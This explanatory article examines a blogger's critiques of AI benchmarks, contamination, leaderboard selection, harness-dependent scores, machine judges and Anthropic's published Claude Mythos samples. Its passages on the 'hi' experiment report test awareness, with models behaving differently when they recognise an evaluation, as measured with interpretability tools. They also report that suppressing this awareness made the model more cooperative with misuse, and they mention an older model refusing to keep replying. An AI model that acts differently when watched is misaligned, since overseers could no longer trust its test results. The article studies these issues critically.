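# Coagulopath's critiques of AI benchmarks, contamination and headline capability claims

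## Who is Coagulopath, and what are the critiques about?

Coagulopath is the pseudonym of a blogger who writes about books, films, music, politics and artificial intelligence (AI) on a site of the same name. In 2026 Coagulopath published "Can Claude Mythos write a good anything?", a satirical review of the writing samples that the AI company Anthropic released with its language model Claude Mythos Preview (a language model is a program that produces text, like the one behind a chatbot). The review is part of a wider dispute about how far to trust the test scores, impressive samples and announcements that AI companies publish about their own models.

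Researchers and journalists provide most of the technical material in that dispute. The Mythos review discusses samples at length and how models react to tests more briefly, but it makes no argument about test questions leaking into training data or about tests that contain wrong answers.

### A critic of books, films and fakes

Much of the blog has nothing to do with AI. Coagulopath's *Firing a Gunn* is about Disney's dismissal of the film director James Gunn over old tweets. Coagulopath blames Disney, while others blamed Gunn or the activist who dug up the tweets. The post compares the case to computer viruses, for which people first blamed the virus writer, then the careless user, and finally the system that let one careless click do so much damage. The same page has a short history of money, from beach pebbles to Bitcoin, in which money depends on people being able to trust that it is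 rare and hard to fake.

Coagulopath also argued that a printed banner at a Columbia University protest, which seemed to show the protesters defending paedophiles, was a plant because of its wording. People who hold such views do not call themselves "pedos", they wrote, and a search of the best-known such organisation's website found the word on only seven of 161 pages, each time in a quotation, in sarcasm or in denial. Coagulopath reads text the same way in the Mythos review, arguing that every piece of text, including what a user types into a chatbot, carries hidden information about whoever wrote it.

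Coagulopath's writing is rude, exaggerated and often very silly. One post describes a wave of newspaper opinion pieces as if it were a mass shooting, and *Tonightmare*, a review of a David Bowie album, calls the melodies "rancid". Readers have to separate the jokes from the claims, which is mostly easy in the Mythos review. The password lost to bathtub ketamine is a joke, and "HitlerBench 6.9" is an invented test that mocks the charts companies print. The complaint that Anthropic showed a short story without the request that produced it is a claim readers can check.

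In *My Favorite Books*, Coagulopath writes that they have read more than two thousand books and now take little pleasure in reading because they notice the author's tricks. They value originality above everything else and would forgive a bad story if it didn't feel too familiar. Language models learn from an enormous amount of existing writing, so a reader this tired of familiar stories will probably judge a model's fiction more harshly than an occasional reader would. Carelessness bothers them most. In an essay on the fantasy painter Frank Frazetta, they defend his painting of sled-pulling bears without harnesses because he left the harnesses out deliberately. They think readers who complain that fiction is unrealistic are really complaining that the author was sloppy.

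Coagulopath still accepts that AI systems improve. In a guide to spotting AI-made images, written around 2024, they told readers to forget the 2022 advice about mangled hands and misspelt signs, since image generators had largely stopped making such errors. They suggested looking for signs of conflicting aims instead. A generated image has to follow the user's request, look coherent and attractive, and satisfy a moderation policy, and it can look subtly odd where those aims clash. A request for a cow, for example, produces a stereotypical one, of a famous breed, in a green field, perhaps with a red barn behind it. They warned that this clue was not a "smoking gun".

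An earlier experiment is closer to a test. In *The Cyberiad*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, a sceptic tries to defeat a poetry-writing machine with an absurd request for a tragic poem about a haircut, which must include love, have six rhyming lines and use only words beginning with *s*. Coagulopath gave the request to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that newer ones have long since replaced, and published the results. They then spent an hour writing their own poem, which they thought could be better and which left out the love. Coagulopath did not score the models, but GPT-3.5's poem has five words that begin with another letter, GPT-4's has nine and Coagulopath's has none, so the newer model did worse by that count. One poem from each is far too little to rank them, and the count doesn't measure whether any of the three poems is good.

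### How a language model learns, and how people test it

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training starts with a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. The training program takes a passage, has the model compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and compares those probabilities with the word that follows. It then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks where a person or a program rewards the better response.

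Training gives the model general skills, so it can add two numbers whose sum appears nowhere in its training text. The model also memorizes some passages nearly word for word, especially those that occur often. A correct answer may come from either skill or memory, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Lem's haircut poem would make a tiny one, with one task scored by counting stray letters. Real benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions. Scoring is simple when each question has one right answer and the testers have an answer key. Stories and essays have no answer key, so testers ask people to rate them or use a **machine judge**, a language model that grades the output of other models. A machine judge is cheap and fast, but its own biases affect the grades.

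Results also depend on how the tester asks. **Elicitation** is the prompting, examples, retries and tools that a tester uses to get the best work a model can do. A prompt is the text the user gives the model. A bare request for a story and a page of careful instructions may produce very different work from the same model, so a score or sample reflects both the model and the method. **Test awareness** is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change how it behaves. Coagulopath stresses this point, arguing that no ordinary user types "hi" hundreds of times in a row, so a model that receives such a prompt has good reason to treat it as a test and perform for the tester.

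Companies report their results in a **system card**, a document that describes a model's tests, abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, calls the model the company's most capable to date and reports "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks. A system card may also include **demonstrations**, which are examples of a model's output that its maker chose to publish. A day after publishing the card, Anthropic listed some corrections, one of which removed a quotation that had been credited to Mythos but came from another model, Claude Opus 4.6. The error was small, but it shows that readers of a demonstration depend on its publisher even to know which model wrote it.

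A **saturated benchmark** is a test on which leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer tells them apart. According to *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, took more than twenty years to saturate. Two later tests of language understanding, GLUE and SQuAD 2.0, took one or two years.

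Benchmarks can also suffer from **contamination**, which is when test questions, answers or close equivalents are in a model's training data. This can happen without anyone cheating. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* explains that most popular benchmarks are on the web or in public code collections, and developers train on much of the web, so test questions get in unless somebody filters them out. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* reports that OpenAI acknowledged parts of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP, were in GPT-4's training data.

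### What a leak does to a score

Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 questions were in a model's training data, along with their answers. The model gets all 30 right, as well as 42 of the 70 questions that are new to it. It scores 72% on the whole benchmark but 60% on the new questions.

The leak adds 12 points, not 30, because the model would have got about 18 of the leaked questions right anyway. In general, if a share *c* of the questions has leaked and the model answers a share *a* of new questions correctly, its score is

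*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

and the excess over its real ability is *c* × (1 − *a*). The excess shrinks as the model gets better. With the same 30 leaked questions, a model that can answer 95% of new ones gains only a point and a half. So heavy contamination does not always mean a badly wrong score, and it does the most damage on hard tests, where an honest score would be low.

Even modest score inflation can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival model has no leaked questions in its training data and answers 68% of all questions correctly. It outscores the first model on new questions, 68% to 60%, but ranks below it on the published chart, 68% to 72%.

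The calculation assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest and that the model has retained every leaked answer. If it gets only 24 of the 30 leaked questions right, the score drops to 66%. An outsider usually doesn't know how many questions leaked or how many answers the model retained, and can't tell from the score alone whether a 72% came from a contaminated model or a clean one. The direct way to check is to write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score falls.

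### Four claims that need separate evidence

Doubts about AI announcements include at least four claims that people tend to merge into one general suspicion. Each could be true even if the other three were false.

One critique is that chosen examples prove little. If a model writes a good story once in twenty tries, a company that generates sixty stories has about a 95% chance of getting at least one good one. If it publishes only that one, readers cannot distinguish this model from one that writes well every time. This can happen even when every benchmark score in the same system card is sound. A published example can also understate what a model can do. Coagulopath saw no sign that Anthropic had prompted Mythos with any care, and guessed that its published story was close to a "lower bound" on what the model could write. A sample would be more informative if the company stated the prompt,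 the number of attempts and how it chose which one to publish.

Another claim is that high scores need not mean good or reliable work. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) similarly argues that the limits of benchmarks undercut an inference many commentators make, that models' general abilities have risen as fast as their scores. The claim could hold even for a test with new questions, a flawless answer key and plenty of room for higher scores. A model might keep to the letter *s* in a thousand poems about haircuts and still write nothing anyone would want to read. It might also answer a question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, which a single run of the test would not reveal. Some benchmarks may still track useful work closely, but only comparing scores with actual work can show which ones do.

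The claim that leaked questions inflate scores is about a particular model's training data, and the test itself may be excellent. If one pupil sees an exam paper the night before, the exam still measures the other pupils properly, and that pupil may also be very good at the subject. Proof of contamination therefore shows that a model's score is unreliable evidence, but the model may still be capable.

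Finally, flawed or saturated tests can mislead even when nothing has leaked. Suppose somebody writes 100 new questions and gets five of the answers in the key wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A model that scores 99% must have matched at least four of the wrong answers, which should worry people more than the lower score. Perhaps it made the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key, or perhaps the key got into its training data. A test with fair questions and a correct key can still be saturated, meaning that it has become too easy for the models taking it. If two models score 97% and 98% on 100 questions, they differ by a single answer, and the score of a model with a 97% chance on each question would typically vary by nearly two points from one such test to the next. The scores still show that both models can do questions of this kind, but they give almost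 no reason to prefer one model to the other.

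## What can a company's chosen examples show about a model?

Stories and jokes have no answer key, so a company that thinks its new model has become funnier or more creative usually has to publish samples. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It withheld the model from the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave access only to partner organisations that maintain important software. Coagulopath could not use the model, so their review is based on what Anthropic chose to publish.

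Coagulopath thought Mythos might be the largest model yet, and was interested in its humour and creativity because people often regard these as strengths of very large models. Coagulopath complains that Anthropic reports improvements in both without "very convincing evidence".

The complaint is fair, although Anthropic claimed less than the review implies. The samples come from a new section called "Impressions", which the company added because outsiders could not try the model. Anthropic tells readers to treat these observations as "illustrative, rather than as evidence" for or against its formal tests. The report that users found Mythos funnier comes from the model's own account. Staff gave it access to internal chat discussions about itself, asked it to describe its habits, and summarised what it wrote. Anthropic warns that Mythos tends to tell "overly crisp stories" in such descriptions,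 and does not say how many users found it funnier.

Anthropic also credits Mythos with a new ability to invent puns and prints three, including "The cartographer's marriage fell apart. Too much projection." The joke is decent, but readers don't know how many bad ones the company threw away.

### Saying "hi" a hundred times

Coagulopath's longest argument about testing concerns an experiment in which a user sends "hi" over and over. Anthropic describes how models before Mythos responded in one-off trials. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote irritated replies, warned that it would stop answering, and then answered "[No response]". Opus 3 treated the repetition as a kind of meditation, Opus 4 offered a fun fact about each number, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies. Mythos was the first model that Anthropic tested this way "at scale", though the company doesn't say how many conversations it ran.

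In most of those conversations, Mythos remarked on the repetition for about seven turns. It then settled on a story, a newsletter or a series of facts and elaborated on it over 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. Its replies eventually shrank to an emoji or two, or a bare "hi". In one conversation, it wrote about eleven animals from "Hi-topia" on a quest against a villain called "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter".

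Anthropic calls the conversations "each creative and unique", but the four summaries it printed are similar in several ways. All four describe a cast of characters, and three use the word "serialized" for the work. One includes a prime number named Doug, and a duck named Doug lives in Hi-topia. Mythos wrote the summaries, so some of the similarity may come from its summarising, and one repeated name proves little. But Anthropic offers no measure of variety to support "unique".

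Coagulopath objects instead to the idea that the model does all this on a whim. They argue that nobody types "hi" hundreds of times except to see how a model will respond. Models have learned from the internet's many guides to training and testing chatbots, so they take strange input for a test. The model then has to guess what the test is for, and creativity or humour is an obvious guess. On this account, the user has accidentally asked for a performance: "You told it to do that. You just didn't know it."

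The claim about users is nearly right. A bored person might type "hi" a hundred times, but that person would also be trying to see what happens. The first "hi" is an ordinary message and becomes strange only when repeated. That could explain why the stories begin after about seven turns, but so could the model running out of ways to return a greeting.

The claim that the model recognises a test needs a measurement, but Coagulopath has none, and Anthropic reports none for the "hi" conversations. Anthropic did look for test awareness in its simulated safety tests, using a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short English descriptions. After removing conversations that openly mentioned testing, the researchers found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and none in 83.0%. In most of the turns with signs of awareness, the model's own text never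 mentioned a test. For comparison, the researchers found signs of awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work, or roughly 0.3%.

Awareness of being tested was much more common in tests than in real work, as Coagulopath would expect. But most turns in those safety tests showed no sign of it, even though the tests are full of contrived situations. That counts against Coagulopath's footnote saying that models assume a test on "any unusual input whatsoever". The rate for a hundred "hi"s could still be very high, because some scenarios produced far more awareness than others and a long conversation gives the model many chances to recognise a test. The percentages are rough, since a second detection method agreed only weakly with the first.

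Awareness does seem to affect some behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness in an earlier version of Mythos, the model cooperated somewhat more with requests for misuse, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little. Someone with access could run the "hi" experiment with the same patterns suppressed and count how often the stories still appear. On the published evidence, Coagulopath's explanation is plausible but untested.

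Coagulopath's last step is that the prompt itself invites whimsy, but Sonnet 3.5 refused to continue when given the same kind of prompt. Even if a long run of "hi"s is a request for comedy, the models respond to it differently, and that difference is evidence about them. Coagulopath could reply that the Sonnet trial was public, since Anthropic links to a post about it, and that later models may have learned from such posts that people enjoy amusing answers, though nobody has shown that this happened.

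Even if every step of Coagulopath's argument is right, it shows only that the stories were not spontaneous. A user who asks for a sonnet and gets a good one still learns that the model can write a sonnet. The objection weakens Anthropic's description of the experiment, in which one model "entertained itself" and another picks a "self-entertainment strategy". It weakens much less the claim that Mythos can keep up a long comic story, which readers could judge for themselves if they had the transcripts.

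### The story without a prompt

Anthropic's staff have a chatbot in their main social channel, with light instructions to reply when someone addresses it or when it has something thoughtful or funny to add. Anthropic published "some of our favorite quotes" from the version that ran on Mythos, including two short stories. For both stories, Anthropic replaced the user's message with a bracketed note saying that the user had requested a short story. Coagulopath reviewed one of them, "The Sign Painter", and began by asking what the prompt was. They hoped it wasn't just "write a story", which they think never produces anything good.

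Coagulopath says they will never use a language model for creative writing, but they give detailed advice on how to do it. They say the user should supply examples of the kind of writing they want and of what to avoid, such as moralising and over-explaining the point. The model should then criticise and rewrite its own draft, while the user checks that the changes aren't making it worse. Three or four other models should also criticise the draft, so that the story doesn't merely suit one model's biases. Finally, the user should generate many stories and keep the best. Coagulopath saw no sign of such effort from Anthropic, so they guessed that the story was close to a "lower bound".

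Other parts of the system card support the general point about elicitation. Anthropic found that Mythos was most useful for programming when it worked alone for long stretches, and that some people who worked with it step by step found it too slow and got less out of it. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark that asks models to locate buttons and other elements in screenshots, Mythos scored 79.5% without tools and 92.8% when it could run Python code. Tools also reversed the ranking of two older models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Opus 4.6 by 65.0% to 57.7% without tools, but lost by 82.4% to 83.1% with them.

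The story is a lower bound on Mythos's best work, but its typical work could be much worse, because staff picked this story as a favourite. Generating many stories and keeping the best is sensible advice for a writer, but in a system card it can hide how the model usually writes. Readers don't know how much a careless prompt may have weakened the sample, or how much careful selection made it better than usual.

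The story is therefore weak evidence either for or against Anthropic. Coagulopath disliked its plot and characters. But if Coagulopath is right that better prompting would have produced a better story, those faults can't show that the company overstated what Mythos can do. Coagulopath's review is also selective, since it leaves out the other story, "the handoff", in which the narrator finds household notes left by a predecessor.

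To find out whether Mythos writes better than Opus 4.6, someone would have to give both models the same prompts, collect several stories from each, and ask readers to compare them without knowing which model wrote which. Hiding the names matters because Anthropic itself credited Mythos with a line that Opus 4.6 wrote.

### Choosing among scores

Companies can choose among test scores in the same way. Coagulopath's review doesn't examine this, and the evidence comes from other writers.

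Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43.

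The researchers then tried this themselves by entering two copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Luck alone produced that gap, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

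The best of several noisy scores is, on average, higher than the true score. If the margins in that experiment are 95% intervals, the typical random error is about ten points, and a company that entered 27 identical copies could expect the best score to be about 20 points too high. More votes would shrink the error. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect with versions that differ in quality, but the simulation is harder to trust than the experiment with real models because they report its result inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another.

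Choosing the best of several different versions is also ordinary product development, and some of the gain may be real. The public benefits from it only if the company releases the version that earned the score, which the Arena did not guarantee. Singh and colleagues don't know how much Meta gained, because they had no access to the scores of its private versions. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, a competitor that enters its own models in the Arena. But their experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's good faith, and their main remedy is to publish every score, including those of private versions.

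Private testing also lets a company collect prompts from the Arena's users with each version it tests. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's further training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a benchmark of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun told an interviewer that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

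A company can also run every test honestly and then choose which results to advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. A buyer comparing two companies' announcements would often find few tests in common. Developers also described the same benchmark as a measure of different skills, depending on how they wanted to present their models.

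Baack and colleagues show that announcements are a poor place to compare models, but their figures don't show that companies hid bad results. The researchers looked at press releases and blog posts and left out the longer technical documents, where a company may report many more scores. Some of the variety must also come from the products, since a model that makes videos and one that writes code need different tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) makes the related point that we can't conclude a model lacks ability just because its developer published no scores.

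Sometimes a company chooses between two scores on the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small interactive puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal. Software called a harness passes the model the state of the puzzle and carries out its moves. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score.

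The pattern continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it reached 100%, but only with the special setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, because a harness can't solve the puzzles without a capable model. The adapted setup is a form of elicitation, which Coagulopath criticised Anthropic for doing too little of. The adapted score measures how well the model can do with software built to suit it, while the standard score allows a fairer comparison with other companies' models. The standard score is also the better guide to recent progress. It rose by 7.6 points between the two versions of Astra, while the adapted score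 had almost no room left to rise.

Companies also choose who reviews a model first. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but complained that enthusiasts had seen it early and sceptics had not. Coagulopath had the same difficulty with Mythos, though Anthropic restricted that model for security reasons.

### Have the companies exaggerated?

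Companies have a lot of room to choose flattering examples, but the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) thinks their leaders were only a little too optimistic about AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he checked 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to 18 months.

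That range is generous, since something that takes 18 months instead of six is a year late. But forecasts that were too low often missed by more. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July.

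Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a milder picture of one year. The median forecast in its survey was 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was too low by about 13 points on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and by 20 on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. So the "almost everyone" claim depends partly on which forecasters one asks and when, though these errors were also underestimates.

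Todd's evidence counters the claim that AI companies' promises are mostly hype. It doesn't show that their samples are representative, because a company could forecast accurately and still publish only its one good story out of sixty. Todd also relies partly on benchmarks, and *The Benchmark Trap* points out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and didn't disclose the partnership until it released its o3 model. If scores on such tests were inflated, forecasters would look more pessimistic than they were.

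Research mathematics avoids most of that problem. A company that announces a proof may have tried a thousand other problems and failed, but the failures don't make the proof wrong, and other mathematicians can check it in a way that nobody can check a short story. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected it to be about 2054 before AI solved an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

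## Does a high score mean good and reliable work?

Coagulopath reviewed "The Sign Painter", the Mythos story in Anthropic's system card. Readers can check several of the review's complaints against the story's text, but several others are purely a matter of taste.

### What is wrong with "The Sign Painter"?

Teodor has painted shop signs for forty years and has been angry for thirty-nine of them because his customers always want the plain version. He keeps the ornate signs nobody bought on a shelf in the back room. His new apprentice paints a tiny serpent into the K of a chemist's sign, has to repaint it plain, and then washes her brushes as roughly as he washes his. Watching her, he stops being angry. He tells her that the plain sign is a gift to the customer and the fancy one is his to keep.

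Coagulopath concedes that the prose "doesn't sound ridiculously AI-written", which they consider a lasting strength of Anthropic's models. They disliked almost everything else.

At the end, Teodor finds that he doesn't mind when the girl paints a cleaner line than his. Coagulopath says this doesn't work because the story never suggested he would mind, which is mostly right. The story mentions earlier that her line was soon as clean as his, but nothing shows him resenting it. Coagulopath also complains, without giving examples, that the story sets up details it never uses. Teodor's wife might be one, since she makes a single good joke and doesn't appear again. But the main props do return. Teodor washes his brushes gently in the last paragraph, and he holds up a blue FISH sign from the shelf when he explains himself.

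Coagulopath is mostly wrong to say that the apprentice "does nothing" and that Teodor has his revelation on his own. His anger goes away while he watches her at the sink, and he later tells her that her serpent let him see his situation "from the outside". She also argues with him, saying that keeping the ornate signs feels like "not using" the skill. A milder complaint would be fair, since she has no name and is there mainly to remind Teodor of himself.

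Coagulopath is right that the moral is stated outright. Teodor explains it aloud at some length, and even says "The plain one is the gift." Many readers dislike this, though not all.

The story's moral disturbed Coagulopath most. They read it as a case against decoration and called it "bizarre, dystopian, evil crap". Their reply is good as an argument about signs. A striking sign would stand out on a street with five coffee shops, and they once chose a restaurant purely because it was called Hungry Thaiger. A small flourish on the C also wouldn't stop anyone from reading COFFEE. But Teodor says the serpent sign is "better", still thinks his customers have no eye, and keeps making ornate signs for himself. He accepts that people want less than he can do, which is a much milder position than opposing beauty. Coagulopath grants that the story softens its position, but still treats Teodor's opinion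 as the model's. One character's opinion, in one story written to an unpublished prompt, can't show what the model's opinion is.

They also laughed at the line in which something that had been standing up in Teodor for thirty-nine years "sat down", though another reader might like it. They missed the small oddity that COFFEE, BREAD and FISH are English while APOTEK is the Scandinavian word for a pharmacy.

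Coagulopath has a stronger case against a horror story they requested from Claude Opus 4.6, because the story contradicts itself, which is a fault whatever one thinks of the prose. Coagulopath liked the last line but found that the layout of the narrator's apartment makes no sense. He lives in a "railroad apartment", where each room opens directly into the next, yet he installs a camera in the hallway. He is also alarmed to find a door between the bedroom and the kitchen, although he must pass that way to reach the bathroom.

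Coagulopath then asked the model to find weaknesses in the story and fix them. In their experience the first revision usually helps, but after three or four the model is fixing things that weren't broken and removing anything unusual. This time even the first revision disappointed them, and it still contained the impossible hallway. That result fits poorly with their own advice to let a model edit its drafts, though they also warn users to watch for damage. They think models have improved less reliably at fiction than at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

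### The parody review and the judges it mocks

The Mythos review ends with a joke. Just as Coagulopath is about to give a verdict, somebody seems to take over the website, and a glowing review follows in distorted letters, signed "Human Site Owner". The reviewer praises the story for having dozens of sentences, many of them short, and reports Likert scores (ratings on a short fixed scale, usually from 1 to 5) of 4.3 to 4.5 for "vocab perplexity". Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so it makes no sense for an audience to rate it. The reviewer also gets the story's title wrong, calling it "The Sign Paper".

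Machine judges turn opinions about writing into numbers. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines how this works on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. The model under test and a baseline model both answer each question. The judge compares the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, giving a short reason for each. It then weighs the criteria for that kind of question and picks one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other. A program converts the verdicts into numbers from 1 to 5 and combines them into a ranking.

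Feuer and colleagues tested whether the judges' verdicts followed from their own ratings. They looked for the weighted sum of the five ratings that best predicted each overall verdict, and measured how much it missed:

unexplained share = Σ(verdict − prediction)² / Σ(verdict − average verdict)²

The share is 0 if the formula reproduces every verdict, and 1 if it does no better than always predicting the average. It was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, between 52% and 61% for QwQ-32B, and between 71% and 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. More complicated formulas barely lowered the share. The judges also barely distinguished between the five criteria. Scores on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so a judge that rated an answer highly for style tended to rate it highly for nearly everything else.

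Calling the unexplained part "noise" goes a little too far. The instructions tell the judge to weigh the criteria differently for different questions, so one fixed formula would miss some verdicts even if the judge followed its instructions perfectly. A judge might also reward a good quality that isn't on the list. But these reasons seem unlikely to account for all of the 90%, and a separate "style" score from such a judge probably reflects its general impression. Feuer and colleagues add that the final ranking hides all this because it looks almost perfectly stable. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes random error but not a consistent preference for the wrong things.

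The four judges are old models, and the questions were general, not requests for fiction. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested judges on stories. They collected 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts, and counted the story with more upvotes as the better one. They dropped pairs with similar vote totals and kept only pairs in which the winner had been posted later, so extra time online couldn't explain its lead. They also balanced the pairs by length, because longer stories tended to win.

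Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, agreed with the voters on 73% of pairs. Small open models agreed on 56% to 60%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Fein and colleagues then trained their own judges on 43,827 other pairs and reached 78%. One kind of trained judge dropped to 72% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

Human readers disagree with each other too, so a judge with 73% agreement wasn't necessarily wrong about the other 27%. Upvotes also reflect a particular kind of taste. When Fein and colleagues read fifty pairs themselves, they found that winners often had a twist or a surprising joke, which suits a forum but isn't all that people want from fiction.

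The last experiment is more relevant to AI writing. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, one of the trained judges picked the best and worst for each prompt, and human readers compared the two. Readers preferred the story the judge had picked as best only 56.4% of the time, even though the best and worst of 64 should be the easiest pair to tell apart. Either the judge was much less reliable on machine-written stories, or the 64 stories were so similar that none was much better than the others.

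The results look worse for machine judges when the readers are professional writers, according to Surge AI. The company has a commercial interest, because it promotes a rival leaderboard judged by writers from its own platform. It examined EQ-Bench, a creative writing benchmark graded by a version of Claude 3.7, and its lowest figure for agreement between the grader and expert writers was 43%.

Surge AI's example is more persuasive than its percentage. A user wanted a story about going from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One model's story used four metaphors in its first five sentences and ended years after college, when the narrator was a divorced lawyer and novelist. All the human judges preferred the other answer. The grader rated the overwritten story higher for coherence, originality and following instructions, and marked it down only for verbosity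 and "poetic overload". It detected the problem, but the fancy prose seems to have gained more points on the other criteria than it lost for those two faults.

### The same story, brilliant or slop

OpenAI published a story in 2025 that divided human readers just as sharply. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked an unreleased model for "a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief" and posted the prompt with the result. The narrator is a language model that invents a woman named Mila, who uses it to imitate a man she has lost. It keeps reminding the reader that she isn't real, and compares its retraining to forgetting.

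Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *They Took MY Job?*. The writer Patrick McKenzie found the story moving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning about AI, called it "obvious slop" and wrote his own story to the same prompt. An OpenAI employee known as Roon preferred the model's story, but had run the project that produced it. Claude 3.7 called it "brilliant", which matters because a version of the same model grades a writing benchmark.

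Zvi thought the story tried far too hard and left nothing for the reader to infer. But he also wrote that almost no people can write good fiction, himself included, and that those who can usually struggle with a text for a long time. Their process is very different from producing a story in one go from a one-line prompt. He quotes another commenter's complaint that critics kept using published work by Borges and David Foster Wallace as the standard.

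Close reading can again base the argument on slightly more than taste. In *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, Mills points to a line comparing the story's constraints to a humming server farm, which is hardly a metaphor because the constraints really are running in a server farm. Mills mainly complains that the model chose the most obvious option at every level, from the theme to individual words. Coagulopath broadly agreed in a comment on the post and reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had produced nearly the same story from Altman's prompt.

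Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* quotes that comment and suggests why readers disagree. On this theory, bad taste means overusing easy tricks that almost everyone enjoys at first. Models probably learned the tricks from raters with little training, who liked them. People who have read a lot of such writing are sick of them. If so, a "creativity" score depends heavily on whose reactions it predicts.

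### Is the model bad, or only the chatbot?

In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that tuning a model with human ratings to make it a polite assistant also makes its writing boring, and that many critics mistake the result for a limit of language models in general. One piece of evidence is that Gwern's fiction samples from GPT-3 in 2020 still read well, even though GPT-4 was far better at programming. Another is that early chatbots struggled to write unrhymed poems, which is strange for models trained on so much poetry.

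Coagulopath's advice on prompting rests on a similar view, but Gwern's explanation makes one part of it, choosing the best of many drafts, less promising. In *mode collapse*, Gwern describes how tuning narrows a model's range until its outputs all start to sound the same. Users can normally get more variety by raising the "temperature", which makes the model choose less probable words more often, but after mode collapse this does little. Choosing the best of fifty stories therefore helps little if they are all alike. Coagulopath had also noticed this repetition, writing in the comment on R1 that asking again was almost pointless because "you just get the same stuff again".

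Gwern's argument is about what a model could do in principle, which is hard to test from outside and little help to someone who can only use the chatbot. It is also dated, since Gwern reports in a later essay, *this last pain graveyard*, that good machine poetry returned in late 2024 and 2025. Gwern mostly credits "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, but also general progress and labs that tackled mode collapse directly. This supports the claim that the blandness wasn't a permanent limit, and it means a critic's list of chatbot habits can quickly go out of date.

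### Knowing the answer and knowing when to stop

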